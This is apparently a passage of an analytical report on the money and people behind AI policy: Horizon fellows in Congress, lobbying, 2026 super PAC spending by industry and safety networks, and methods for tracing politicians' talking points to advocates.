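The investigation drew most attention for its reporting on the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead on AI legislation. Each of the three senators had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

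It is harder to establish what the fellows did in government. Open Philanthropy said on a web page that fellows would draft legislation and educate members of Congress. Photographs show at least two of them, one from Rounds's office and one from Heinrich's, at the Senate's closed AI forum in September 2023.

Some of the offices described more limited roles for their fellows. Young's spokesman said his fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Commerce Committee said its fellow had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law about semiconductors and research funding. Heinrich's office said senior aides always supervised its fellow. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not reply.

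Politicians' offices have an obvious reason to play down outside help, but some of these details should affect the count. If Young's office was right, at most two of Schumer's three lieutenants had a fellow who worked mainly on AI. Hawley backed the same licensing framework as Blumenthal, and Politico named no Horizon fellow in his office. A senator could evidently support licensing without a fellow, though Blumenthal's may still have shaped the text.

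### Who chose the fellows

Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon in 2022, and critics suspected that the fellowship existed to put people with the funder's views into useful offices. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the fellowship did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said that the funder had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were running the programme as Open Philanthropy consultants.

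Zwetsloot described how fellows are placed to The Chronicle of Philanthropy in November 2023. Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy works, then talk to offices and think tanks that might host them. If a fellow and a host agree to a match, Horizon pays the fellow for a year or two. The fellow and the host decide what the fellow works on. Zwetsloot's examples of this work included auditing AI tools for equity and studying biotechnology research in Russia.

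Under this arrangement, a senator's office can turn down any fellow it dislikes, but Horizon decides who gets into the pool. If Horizon admitted only people who feared extinction from AI, any fellow an office chose would share that fear. Admission therefore matters more than placement, and the evidence on admission is mixed.

In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship was open to people who shared its concern with global catastrophes and the long-run effects of technology. It also wrote that it valued "ideological diversity" and that candidates need not hold any particular worldview. By the time Politico looked, this language was gone from Horizon's web page about the fellowship. The wording did not make belief a requirement, but an applicant who read it would have known what the funder cared about.

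A programme can also attract like-minded people without screening anyone. Effective altruism's online opportunities board lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under AI safety and policy, where people already worried about AI are likely to look for work. Horizon also recruits elsewhere, including through university job boards at Rutgers and Binghamton.

The best evidence would come from comparing the fellows' earlier jobs and published views with those of other AI staff in Congress, but neither Politico nor later critics did this. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes a source close to Horizon who said that fellows held a wide range of views, and it notes that some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. The source may be biased, but readers can check the essays themselves.

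Levine and Zwetsloot both pointed out that other groups pay for fellows in Congress, naming TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). TechCongress has placed 140 technology experts in congressional offices over about 11 years, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). One of them, Victoria Houed, worked on a broadband bill and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. The practice of having outside-funded fellows work on legislation therefore predates Horizon. AAAS is a weaker example for the defence, because Google and Microsoft helped pay for AI staffers through it, and critics objected to that too.

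### What the rules allow

Politico traced the legal basis for these fellowships to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits, usually for up to two years at a time. The agency and the lending organization agree on who pays. Borrowed employees are subject to the federal conflict-of-interest law, which bars officials from handling matters in which they or their employer have a financial interest.

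Congress has its own rules for fellows. House ethics guidance generally forbids private support for official work but makes an exception for fellowships that are mainly educational. Under that guidance, offices should not give fellows duties that benefit their sponsor. Senate Rule 41 requires people who work full time in an office for more than 90 days on an outside payroll to accept the Senate's code of conduct in writing, and their supervisor must report who pays them.

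These rules fit Horizon badly because they mainly cover employers or sponsors that stand to benefit, and Horizon has nothing obvious to gain from an AI bill. Open Philanthropy, which supported the fellows through Horizon, said it wanted to prevent catastrophes. Levine called it misguided to think that the funder or its grantees wanted to make money. An official could therefore follow every rule while a fellow worked on the subject that the original donor wanted to influence.

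Tim Stretton's proposal to keep fellows off issues in which their funder has a policy interest would close that gap. He also said that fellows should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on topics where their backers might gain, and he regarded Horizon's fellows as staffers from the AI industry. If his standard were applied evenly, Congress would lose many other fellows. For example, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which presumably has views on health policy, runs a programme that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill. TechCongress's founder modelled his own programme on it.

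David Skaggs, a former congressional ethics official, wanted full disclosure. He compared the arrangement to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee using an arm's-length foundation to fund foreign-policy experts in Congress. His analogy does not imply that the donor wants to profit, so it fits Open Philanthropy better than the conflict-of-interest charge does. Disclosure would have let a senator's constituents weigh the fellow's advice for themselves without Congress losing the fellow.

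### Horizon since 2023

The Horizon Institute for Public Service grew after the investigation. In a job advertisement, it says it has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, mostly in AI and biotechnology policy, and is training and placing another 35 in 2026, its largest cohort, which would bring the total to at least 115. Pay has also risen, from a base salary of $105,000 for most fellows and $70,000 for junior ones in 2023 to between $78,000 and more than $190,000 for the 2027 cohort.

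Horizon's funding has broadened, though it is hard to say by how much. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million (39 percent). Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage charitable accounts for donors who can remain anonymous. Nearly half of the money therefore has no publicly known source, so outsiders cannot check Horizon's claim that its donors span the ideological spectrum.

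Horizon also says it refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. That rule would stop a donor who asked for a vote on a bill, but not one who expected more fellows with technical training to lead to more regulation and so had no need to ask for anything.

Most fellows stay in the field. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) repeats Horizon's claim that over 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government jobs. TechCongress says two-thirds of its graduates went into public service or nonprofits. The two programmes count different kinds of job, but Horizon's figure is high, and it means a two-year grant can lead to a much longer presence in government.

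Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* offers some rare direct evidence on whether fellows would have gone into government anyway. Founders Pledge, which advises donors and recommends Horizon to them, interviewed several current and former fellows, and all of them felt the programme had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. People tend to speak well of a programme that paid them, and Founders Pledge does not say how many it interviewed. But their answer is plausible, because few of their peers were making the same move unaided. Founders Pledge says that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs go into government.

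The criticism has changed since 2023. Politico's sources feared that the fellows would help OpenAI and Anthropic by promoting licences. The Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, focused on limits on selling advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support. It found two fellows whose Horizon profiles mentioned export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls. Both received offers to stay in government.

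The Examiner's main example was Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Horizon replied that host organisations direct everything its fellows do. The Examiner also reported that national security hawks tend to favour export controls, which gives Banks a reason to write such a bill even without a fellow. To show that the fellow influenced the bill, a critic would need drafts or emails, or a comparison with similar Republicans who had no fellow.

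Horizon does not appear partisan. The Examiner counted nine of its fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Cause IQ, which compiles information from charities' filings, lists Michael Kratsios as a board member, and he became President Trump's science adviser in 2025. Horizon's recent advertisements list the White House and the Department of War among the hosts, even though Trump officials now campaign against effective altruists. Bipartisan placement does not rule out a shared view of AI risk, since x-risk advocates have courted both parties from the start.

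### People who changed employers

The same people move between the funder, the think tanks, the AI companies and the government. Matheny is the clearest example. He founded CSET with Open Philanthropy's money, oversaw technology and security policy in the Biden White House, where Alstott worked with him, and then moved to RAND. In September 2023 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, and he left that December. RAND said it had reviewed the position for conflicts and that he had no financial stake. He once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner.

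Before he founded Horizon, Zwetsloot worked at OpenAI as a contractor for a few months and helped launch CSET. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser recommended Open Philanthropy's first gift to RAND and was also one of Anthropic's four board members, though Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic himself in 2025.

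Ties this close can explain why several institutions put forward the same ideas at once, and why an official who consults three of them may not be getting three independent opinions. They are weaker evidence that the think tanks serve the AI companies. Matheny recommended licences while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them as a way of "picking winners". Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, was employed at CSET while she sat on OpenAI's board, and in November 2023 she voted to remove Altman as chief executive.

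Politico made the same charge about Britain, saying that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "now largely dominate" the government's efforts to regulate advanced AI. It gave no names or numbers. Britain's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) did hire senior staff from AI companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, at OpenAI. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute made Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, its head of AI safety.

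Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* observes that many of the people who understand AI well already work for the companies with the largest stake in its regulation. An institute that tests advanced models would probably recruit from those companies regardless of its staff's beliefs about extinction. To support the word "dominate", Politico would have needed a staff list, a stated test for who counts as affiliated, and some evidence that those people made the main decisions.

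### Counting the posts

The American figures have a similar problem. Fifteen fellows in congressional offices may be many or few, depending on how many posts they are compared with. Neither Politico nor the Examiner gives a total for congressional posts on AI, so the third row of this table uses an invented figure.

| What is counted | Horizon fellows | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices of members of Congress | 15 | 535 | 3% |
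| Fellows that Horizon and TechCongress have placed in Congress | 15 | 155 | 10% |
| Congressional staff who work mainly on AI, supposing there are 60 | 15 | 60 | 25% |
| Schumer's three lieutenants on AI in 2023 | 3 | 3 | 100% |

Critics can truthfully say that all three of Schumer's lieutenants had a Horizon fellow, and defenders that about 97 percent of members' offices had none. The lieutenants are the better group for judging who was near the Senate's AI bills in 2023, because the 97 percent figure covers hundreds of offices that were doing little on AI. But there were only three lieutenants, and the share with a fellow falls to two-thirds if Young's biosecurity fellow is excluded.

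The shares also depend on how time is counted. Horizon's 15 fellows did not all serve at once. If only five were in place on a given day, the share in the third row would fall from 25 percent to 8 percent. Horizon's share of the placements made by it and TechCongress, however, rises from 10 percent to about 28 percent when measured per year. TechCongress took about 11 years to place its 140 fellows, or roughly 13 a year, while Horizon took about three years to place 15, or five a year.

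Even an accurate figure for the share of AI posts held by Horizon fellows would not show what difference the fellows made. Suppose Horizon fellows held 15 of 60 AI posts, and that without Horizon, other people would have filled nine of the 15 and six would have stayed empty. Horizon's effect would then depend on how the advice of the nine fellows differed from the advice other people would have given in those posts, and on where the offices that hosted the other six would otherwise have gone for help.

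Horizon's defenders compare its fellows with company lobbying. Transformer reports that when Congress lacks its own expertise, companies fill the gap with briefings that suit their interests. Two critics, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, would compare the fellows with specialists in the harms of existing AI systems. Civil rights and consumer groups held a Capitol Hill briefing on those harms in September 2023, but Raji thought the x-risk network had far more money and was far better organised.

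Some congressional staff now turn to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative aides in AI policy. Its chief economist, Samuel Hammond, told Transformer that aides come to him saying only that their boss wants to do something on AI. The think tank has also hosted Horizon fellows, and Longterm Wiki lists it as a recipient of grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives. An office that turned down a Horizon fellow and called Hammond instead could still be getting advice partly funded by x-risk donors.

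## Lobbying and election spending on both sides

Lobbying and election spending are better documented than fellowships. X-risk advocates and AI companies file reports under the same American rules, so the size of their lobbies can be compared. Companies spend far more than advocates on lobbying officials. In the 2026 elections the two sides spent similar amounts, and sources differ on which spent more.

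### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

Spending on AI lobbying in Washington reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026), with Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet among the companies spending millions. OpenAI and Anthropic are newer to lobbying, but both spent more in the first quarter of 2026 than in any previous quarter.

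The $130 million is a rough figure. A company's lobbying report gives one sum for the quarter, covering every subject its lobbyists raised, so outsiders cannot separate what Microsoft spent on AI from what it spent on taxes or defence contracts. Anyone calculating a total for AI lobbying has to estimate each company's share or count the full sum in any report that mentions AI. Not all of the money was spent opposing safety rules, since companies also lobby about chip exports, copyright and government purchases, and Anthropic supports some of the rules that x-risk advocates want.

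The companies would still be well ahead even if the $130 million total for 2025 overstated AI lobbying fivefold. The remaining $26 million would be a large sum for a handful of nonprofits to spend on lobbyists. A charity that uses the dollar test may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, so matching the full total would take 130 charities spending the legal maximum. 501(c)(4) groups, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, have no such ceiling, but those that registered between 2023 and 2025 are far smaller than Microsoft or Meta.

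The European Union's transparency register, unlike Britain's, covers organisations whose own staff do the lobbying, but its figures don't allow a direct comparison between companies and nonprofits. Companies estimate their annual spending on lobbying, while organisations without commercial interests report their total budget. Comparing the Future of Life Institute's entry with Meta's would therefore make the nonprofit look like a much bigger lobbyist than it is.

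### The fights of 2024 and 2025

The industry began to organise against x-risk advocates in earnest in 2024. In Washington, companies and investors argued that fears of extinction were overblown. In California, Meta, Google, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most advanced models. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had written the bill, and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund co-sponsored it. Anthropic gave an amended version tentative support, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling it too broad and likely to stifle innovation (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

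The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group run by x-risk advocates, opened in 2023 to press Congress for binding rules on advanced AI and had closed by mid-2025 because it ran out of money. Its closure is some evidence against critics who see the movement as a single, centrally financed operation, since the movement's big donors could easily have paid to keep a small Washington office open and chose not to.

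Anthropic went on to endorse other state bills. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group called Chamber of Progress and used to work on public policy at Google, told Rogelberg that the industry's super PACs were a direct response to Anthropic's push for those laws. He doubted that any of it would "have happened necessarily" otherwise. Donors on the safety side say the industry moved first. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, said he started giving after he saw the industry's early fundraising (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). He did not want fear of a rich opponent to keep politicians quiet about AI.

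### Who paid for the two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to replace state AI laws with one light federal rulebook. It had raised nearly $76 million by 14 October 2026, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*, and $75 million of that came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*.

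The network itself gave a much larger figure in April, saying that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, Axios reported. The difference may consist of pledges and of money held by Build American AI, a nonprofit in the network that does not have to name its donors. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after a revolt among OpenAI's staff, and Leading the Future's filings show no new donations for the third quarter of 2026 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). A spokesman for Ron Conway, another early donor, said that Conway regretted having given.

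Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Two former congressmen lead it, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group's nonprofit arm claimed at the end of June to have raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. If both figures are right, Anthropic supplied $40 million of at least $100 million. The public cannot identify most of the other donors. A few are known because they gave directly to the network's super PACs, which must name donors. They include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and some Anthropic researchers.

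Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that it not be spent on elections, Sledge reported. The condition probably reduces total election spending less than it seems to. If Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's staff and policy work, other donors' money that would have paid for them can go to a super PAC instead.

Neither network is very transparent. Leading the Future names its largest donors, but two of its super PACs, American Mission and Think Big, are accused of hiding where their money went. In a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the Campaign Legal Center alleged that they sent over 90 percent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026).

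### Adding up the spending

The most useful figure for comparing the sides is independent expenditure, money spent urging voters to support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. Super PACs report it to the FEC within a day or two when an election is close. The total a committee pays out is misleading because it can include transfers to other committees. Leading the Future paid out $52 million by mid-October, but $47 million of that went to other committees, mainly its own affiliates, and it made no independent expenditures itself. Adding its transfers to its affiliates' advertising would count the same dollars twice.

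Advocates most often cite spending figures from a tracker run by Transformer, a publication about AI. Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, used it to estimate that groups favouring regulation had spent $44.4 million up to 6 November and groups aligned with the industry $27.9 million. The industry figure is almost certainly too low. Three weeks earlier, Hashim and Irwin, who write for Transformer, reported that one industry-aligned group, Leading the Future, had already spent $28.4 million, and it kept spending after that.

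PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, a count based on FEC filings up to 11 November, puts the industry network at $36.0 million, with $27.9 million spent in favour of candidates and $8.2 million against one, Alex Bores of New York. The lower total seems to leave out the spending against Bores. A third tracker supports this reading. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. That is close to the roughly $80 million reached by adding $36.0 million to $44.4 million, whereas adding $27.9 million gives only $72 million.

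The side in the lead also changed during the year. In late April, the Transformer tracker showed the industry ahead by more than two to one, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

| Date and source | Industry-aligned | Favouring regulation | Groups in the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April, Civic Tech Field Guide | $8.1 million | $3.3 million | All "pro-safety" super PACs |
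| Late June, Rogelberg | $22 million | Nearly $28 million | All "pro-safety" super PACs |
| 6 November, Gage | $27.9 million (probably too low) | $44.4 million | Safety and populist super PACs |
| 11 November, PaidForPolitics | $36.0 million | $26.8 million | Public First's super PACs only |

The ranking is reversed in the last row, where Leading the Future's own super PACs spent about $9 million more on candidates than Public First's did. This does not fit well with the totals that circulated after the election, which were more than $63 million for Public First and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Those totals presumably include other costs, such as staff, advertising that names no candidate, and grants to other groups. PaidForPolitics leaves out such grants, including the $3 million Public First gave to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress.

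Full post-election reports were due on 3 December and may change these figures. In reports filed that day, President Trump's super PAC disclosed spending $471 million, according to Political Wire's *Trump's Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026), about six times as much as all AI super PACs combined.

### Who counts as "pro-safety"

Public First's super PACs accounted for $26.8 million of the $44.4 million for all groups favouring regulation. Much of the remaining $17.6 million or so came from people whose main worry is not extinction. Gage sorts the groups by what they believe and puts two of the newer ones, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, among the "AI populists", who think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology. Guardrails Alliance takes money from AI workers and from two unions for teachers and professors. Rob Flaherty, a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential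 campaign, co-leads Tomorrow Together, which announced $4 million of spending in October.

Other groups are harder to place. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, backs You Can Push Back, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street back Dream NYC. Larsen may or may not worry about extinction. Curi calls Guardrails Alliance, which raised $11.7 million partly from tech workers, an AI safety group. That description is reasonable, but including such groups can quickly increase a total for "AI safety" without any new x-risk money.

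Public First's $26.8 million is therefore a better estimate than $44.4 million of what x-risk advocates spent on federal candidates. It still excludes money that x-risk donors gave elsewhere, and it includes money from people who gave to Public First for reasons other than x-risk.

The industry total is also incomplete. PaidForPolitics does not include Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group that spent about $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates, in the $36.0 million. Meta also set up its own super PACs to elect friendly candidates in California and other states, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. Counts of spending on congressional races leave that money out, although much of the fight over AI rules takes place in state legislatures.

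Since the trackers all draw on FEC filings, readers can check the sums. The labels need more care because some of the people who choose them have a stake. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, is a nonprofit that has received money from Open Philanthropy. Transformer's editor, Hashim, wrote in October that voters overwhelmingly wanted AI regulation and that Leading the Future had "placed the wrong bet". The progressive campaign group Demand Progress runs a site called AI Money Watch, which follows only Leading the Future, according to Radio Free's *new website tracks ai dark money campaign spending*. White relies on her readers for money. She is critical of both networks and describes Public First as one that "claims to be pushing for stronger AI regulation".

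Transformer's tracker also groups individual donors by employer. This helps show how people at OpenAI donate, but a researcher who gives to a candidate OpenAI's president wants to defeat is still listed under OpenAI.

### New York's 12th district

The largest contest between the two sides was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who once worked for the data company Palantir, had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which makes AI companies report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025 he entered the race to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from a safe Democratic seat. Leading the Future's network began attacking him soon afterwards. In one early advertisement, it warned that laws such as the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm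 elections* (2026).

Groups favouring regulation spent about $19 million to help Bores, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Public First contributed around $15 million of the $19 million, which was more than half of what its super PACs spent on candidates in the election.

Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won 39 percent of the vote. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI camps that he would not take his cues from either.

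Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, so the race does not show that $8 million of attacks on Bores outweighed $19 million of support for him. Just before the vote, WKAR suggested that the advertising had mainly made Bores better known in a crowded field. If so, the attacks may have helped him a little. Without polling that separates people who saw the advertisements from people who did not, nobody can tell how he would have done if neither network had spent money on the race.

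The industry network Leading the Future spent $8 million and got little policy benefit from it either. Lasher, who became the congressman, had also campaigned on AI safety, and by October he was calling for aggressive federal regulation of AI companies. He wanted much the same policy as the candidate the network had opposed.

Kovacevich thinks both networks were really sending a message to other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future wanted to show them that anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry would become a target, and Public First wanted to show them that such a person would have wealthy backers. If he is right, the result in Manhattan matters less than whether legislators elsewhere became more cautious. His own trade group has an interest in these fights, but his explanation would account for why two networks spent about $23 million on a single safe seat.

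### Why win rates mislead

Both networks publish lists of winning candidates they supported. By one count from mid-2026, candidates backed by Leading the Future had won 25 of the 26 primaries decided by then. That count doesn't measure the effect of the group's support, because many of those candidates might have won without it.

AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, Rogelberg reported, and incumbents seldom lose primaries. Suppose each of the 26 candidates had a 95 percent chance of winning without any help:

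$$26 \times 0.95 = 24.7$$

The network should then have expected about 25 wins even if its advertisements changed no votes, and it would have won at least 25 about 62 percent of the time. An organisation that had no influence but was good at picking favourites would usually achieve this record. The record is also compatible with real influence, because raising a candidate's chance of winning from 95 to 99 percent adds almost nothing to the expected number of wins.

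A lopsided victory is also weak evidence that spending decided a race. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC in the OpenAI co-founder's network spent $877,000 backing his opponent. "I got crushed", he said in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Few advertising campaigns shift a result by 30 points, so his opponent might well have won comfortably without one, even if he is right that he could not compete with such sums.

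Another reason candidates' victories are poor evidence about AI policy is that most of the advertisements did not mention AI. One assured Utah Republicans that Trump trusted Celeste Maloy, and another praised Val Hoyle of Oregon for standing up to drug companies. Voters persuaded by these ads were not voting for or against a federal AI law. Some of the industry's money also supported people who disagree with it. Leading the Future's network spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

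### The November results

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in November 2026, and a candidate's party predicted the result far better than the source of the money did. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* measured the share of each group's general-election spending that backed winners. WinSenate, which supports Democrats, spent $281.5 million and scored 100 percent. SLF PAC, which supports Republicans, spent more, $345.1 million, and scored 3 percent, so the scores are a poor measure of how well each group's advertising worked.

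The races involving AI money followed the same pattern. Public First supported candidates from both parties for the same cause, so its record comes close to a natural comparison between the parties. Its Democrats won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, where Wiener took a House seat. Its Republicans lost in two Texas districts, Alabama and Florida, and only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. In Florida, the industry network backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat the Republican favoured by Public First. The candidates' parties alone would have been enough to predict nearly all of these results.

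Leading the Future entered three competitive general elections, backing a Republican each time, and lost all of them. Its largest bet was Darline Graham, a Senate candidate in South Carolina. Estimates of what the network spent on her range from $2.3 million to $4.8 million, depending partly on whether they include its new super PAC for data centres. But the network put most of its general-election money into safe seats, so 69 percent of its spending in called races backed winners. The network and its opponents can therefore give very different accounts of its record that are both accurate.

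Among the populist groups, all six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Supporters called this 11 for 11, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so ten candidates lost. Nine were Republicans in a very bad year for the party, and Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the wave against Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democrat in a Los Angeles district, so the wave cannot explain his defeat. His is the only result on the list that might help a researcher judge whether the money mattered.

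AI mattered to voters in November, mostly because of data centres, the large buildings that house the computers that run AI systems. Voters in ten states went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Almost 20 were in Ohio, and the industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats in key races.

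X-risk advocates cannot claim these votes as support for their own argument. People who object to a data centre mostly talk about the environment, power bills and the quality of life nearby. A company could satisfy many of these voters by building elsewhere or paying for its own electricity, but neither would reduce the risk of extinction. Still, the votes made the industry's support a liability for candidates, which helped x-risk advocates whether or not voters shared their fears. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and he attributed the retreat to public hostility.

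### Where to count Anthropic

The x-risk cause has an organised lobby, including Public First and the registered groups in Washington, and the remaining disagreement is about its size. The industry spends much more on lobbying however one classifies Anthropic, because Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet account for so much of the total. For election spending, the comparison depends heavily on how one classifies Anthropic.

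The Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic as part of the industry. It calculates that AI companies, their leaders and their investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups before the midterms. If that total includes all of Anthropic's $40 million, counting Anthropic on the x-risk side instead reduces the industry's total to about $140 million. It also means that the x-risk lobby has a corporate sponsor worth close to a trillion dollars, whereas under the Center's classification Anthropic and OpenAI's backers are rivals within one industry, and x-risk advocates have the help of one firm.

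It is sensible to report Anthropic's spending separately and compare the two sides with that spending counted first on one and then on the other. The company's commercial interest in regulation bears on the separate question of undue influence, and no one can tell from the filings whether it gave out of conviction, for advantage or for both.

Donations from the staff of AI companies are likely to make the classification even harder. Curi found that individual donors to candidates favouring regulation in 2026 included researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. OpenAI staff also helped persuade the company's president not to make his second donation to the opposing side. Many of these people hold shares. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to go public, after which employees will be able to sell their shares much more easily.

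Employees' political donations could be large. If the employees of a company worth $1 trillion owned a tenth of it and gave one-thousandth of their holdings to political causes, they would give $100 million, more than all the AI super PACs together spent on candidates in 2026. Nobody knows how much the employees will give, or to whom. Some will support x-risk groups, some will support their employer's position, and many will presumably give nothing. But Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC both raised money from AI workers before either company had gone public. Leading the Future ended the election with more than $20 million unspent and says it is planning for 2028.

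## Tracing politicians' statements back to advocates

Spending records show which politicians a donor wanted in office, but not whether those politicians took up the donor's argument. Speeches are better evidence of that. They have dates, and official reporters transcribe many of them word for word, so anyone can compare what a senator said in November with what an advocate published in May.

### What a match can prove

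Four kinds of evidence help to trace a talking point, and each of them can mislead.

| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The advocate used the point first | The advocate could be the source | Somebody else may have used it earlier still |
| Both used the same distinctive wording | The words passed between them, perhaps through other people | Both may have copied a third text |
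| The two were in contact beforehand | The advocate had a chance to persuade | The politician may have taken the meeting because they already agreed |
| The politician used to say something else | Something changed what the politician says in public | An event may have changed it |

Dates are most useful for ruling sources out. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI might kill everyone. Common Dreams reported that Sanders seized on the warning and added, "That is why I will soon be introducing legislation to ban superintelligence". But he had already announced the bill, so Coxon cannot have been the reason for it, though he gave Sanders a new argument.

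Exact wording is much more useful than dates for tracing an idea to its source. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites a 2014 warning about human extinction by the physicist Stephen Hawking, and I. J. Good was writing about the control of intelligent machines in 1965. A politician who mentions extinction today could have picked up the idea almost anywhere.

### How computers compare texts

The simplest programs look for text reuse, passages where two documents have nearly the same words in the same order. A common method, local alignment, adds points for each matching word, subtracts them for each word that differs or is missing, and picks the passage with the highest score.

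Suppose the program adds 2 points for each matching word and subtracts 1 for each difference. The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 extinction statement has 22 words, so a speech that repeats it exactly scores 44. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the research, quotes only the first 12 words and scores 24. A senator who says that AI "risks human extinction" scores 2, or 3 if the program treats "risk" and "risks" as the same word. The method is therefore very good at finding quotations but nearly useless for finding an idea that a speaker has reworded.

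Political scientists have used text reuse to study legislation. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2015), in *Cracking the black box of lawmaking*, followed a seven-page bill about mortgage subsidies for service personnel as it grew into the Affordable Care Act, at more than 900 pages. Their coding scheme, as *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) describes it, includes a category for passages on the same topic that contain different ideas. Speeches about advanced AI often belong in that category, since two senators can both talk about superintelligence when one wants to ban it and the other wants to build it before China does.

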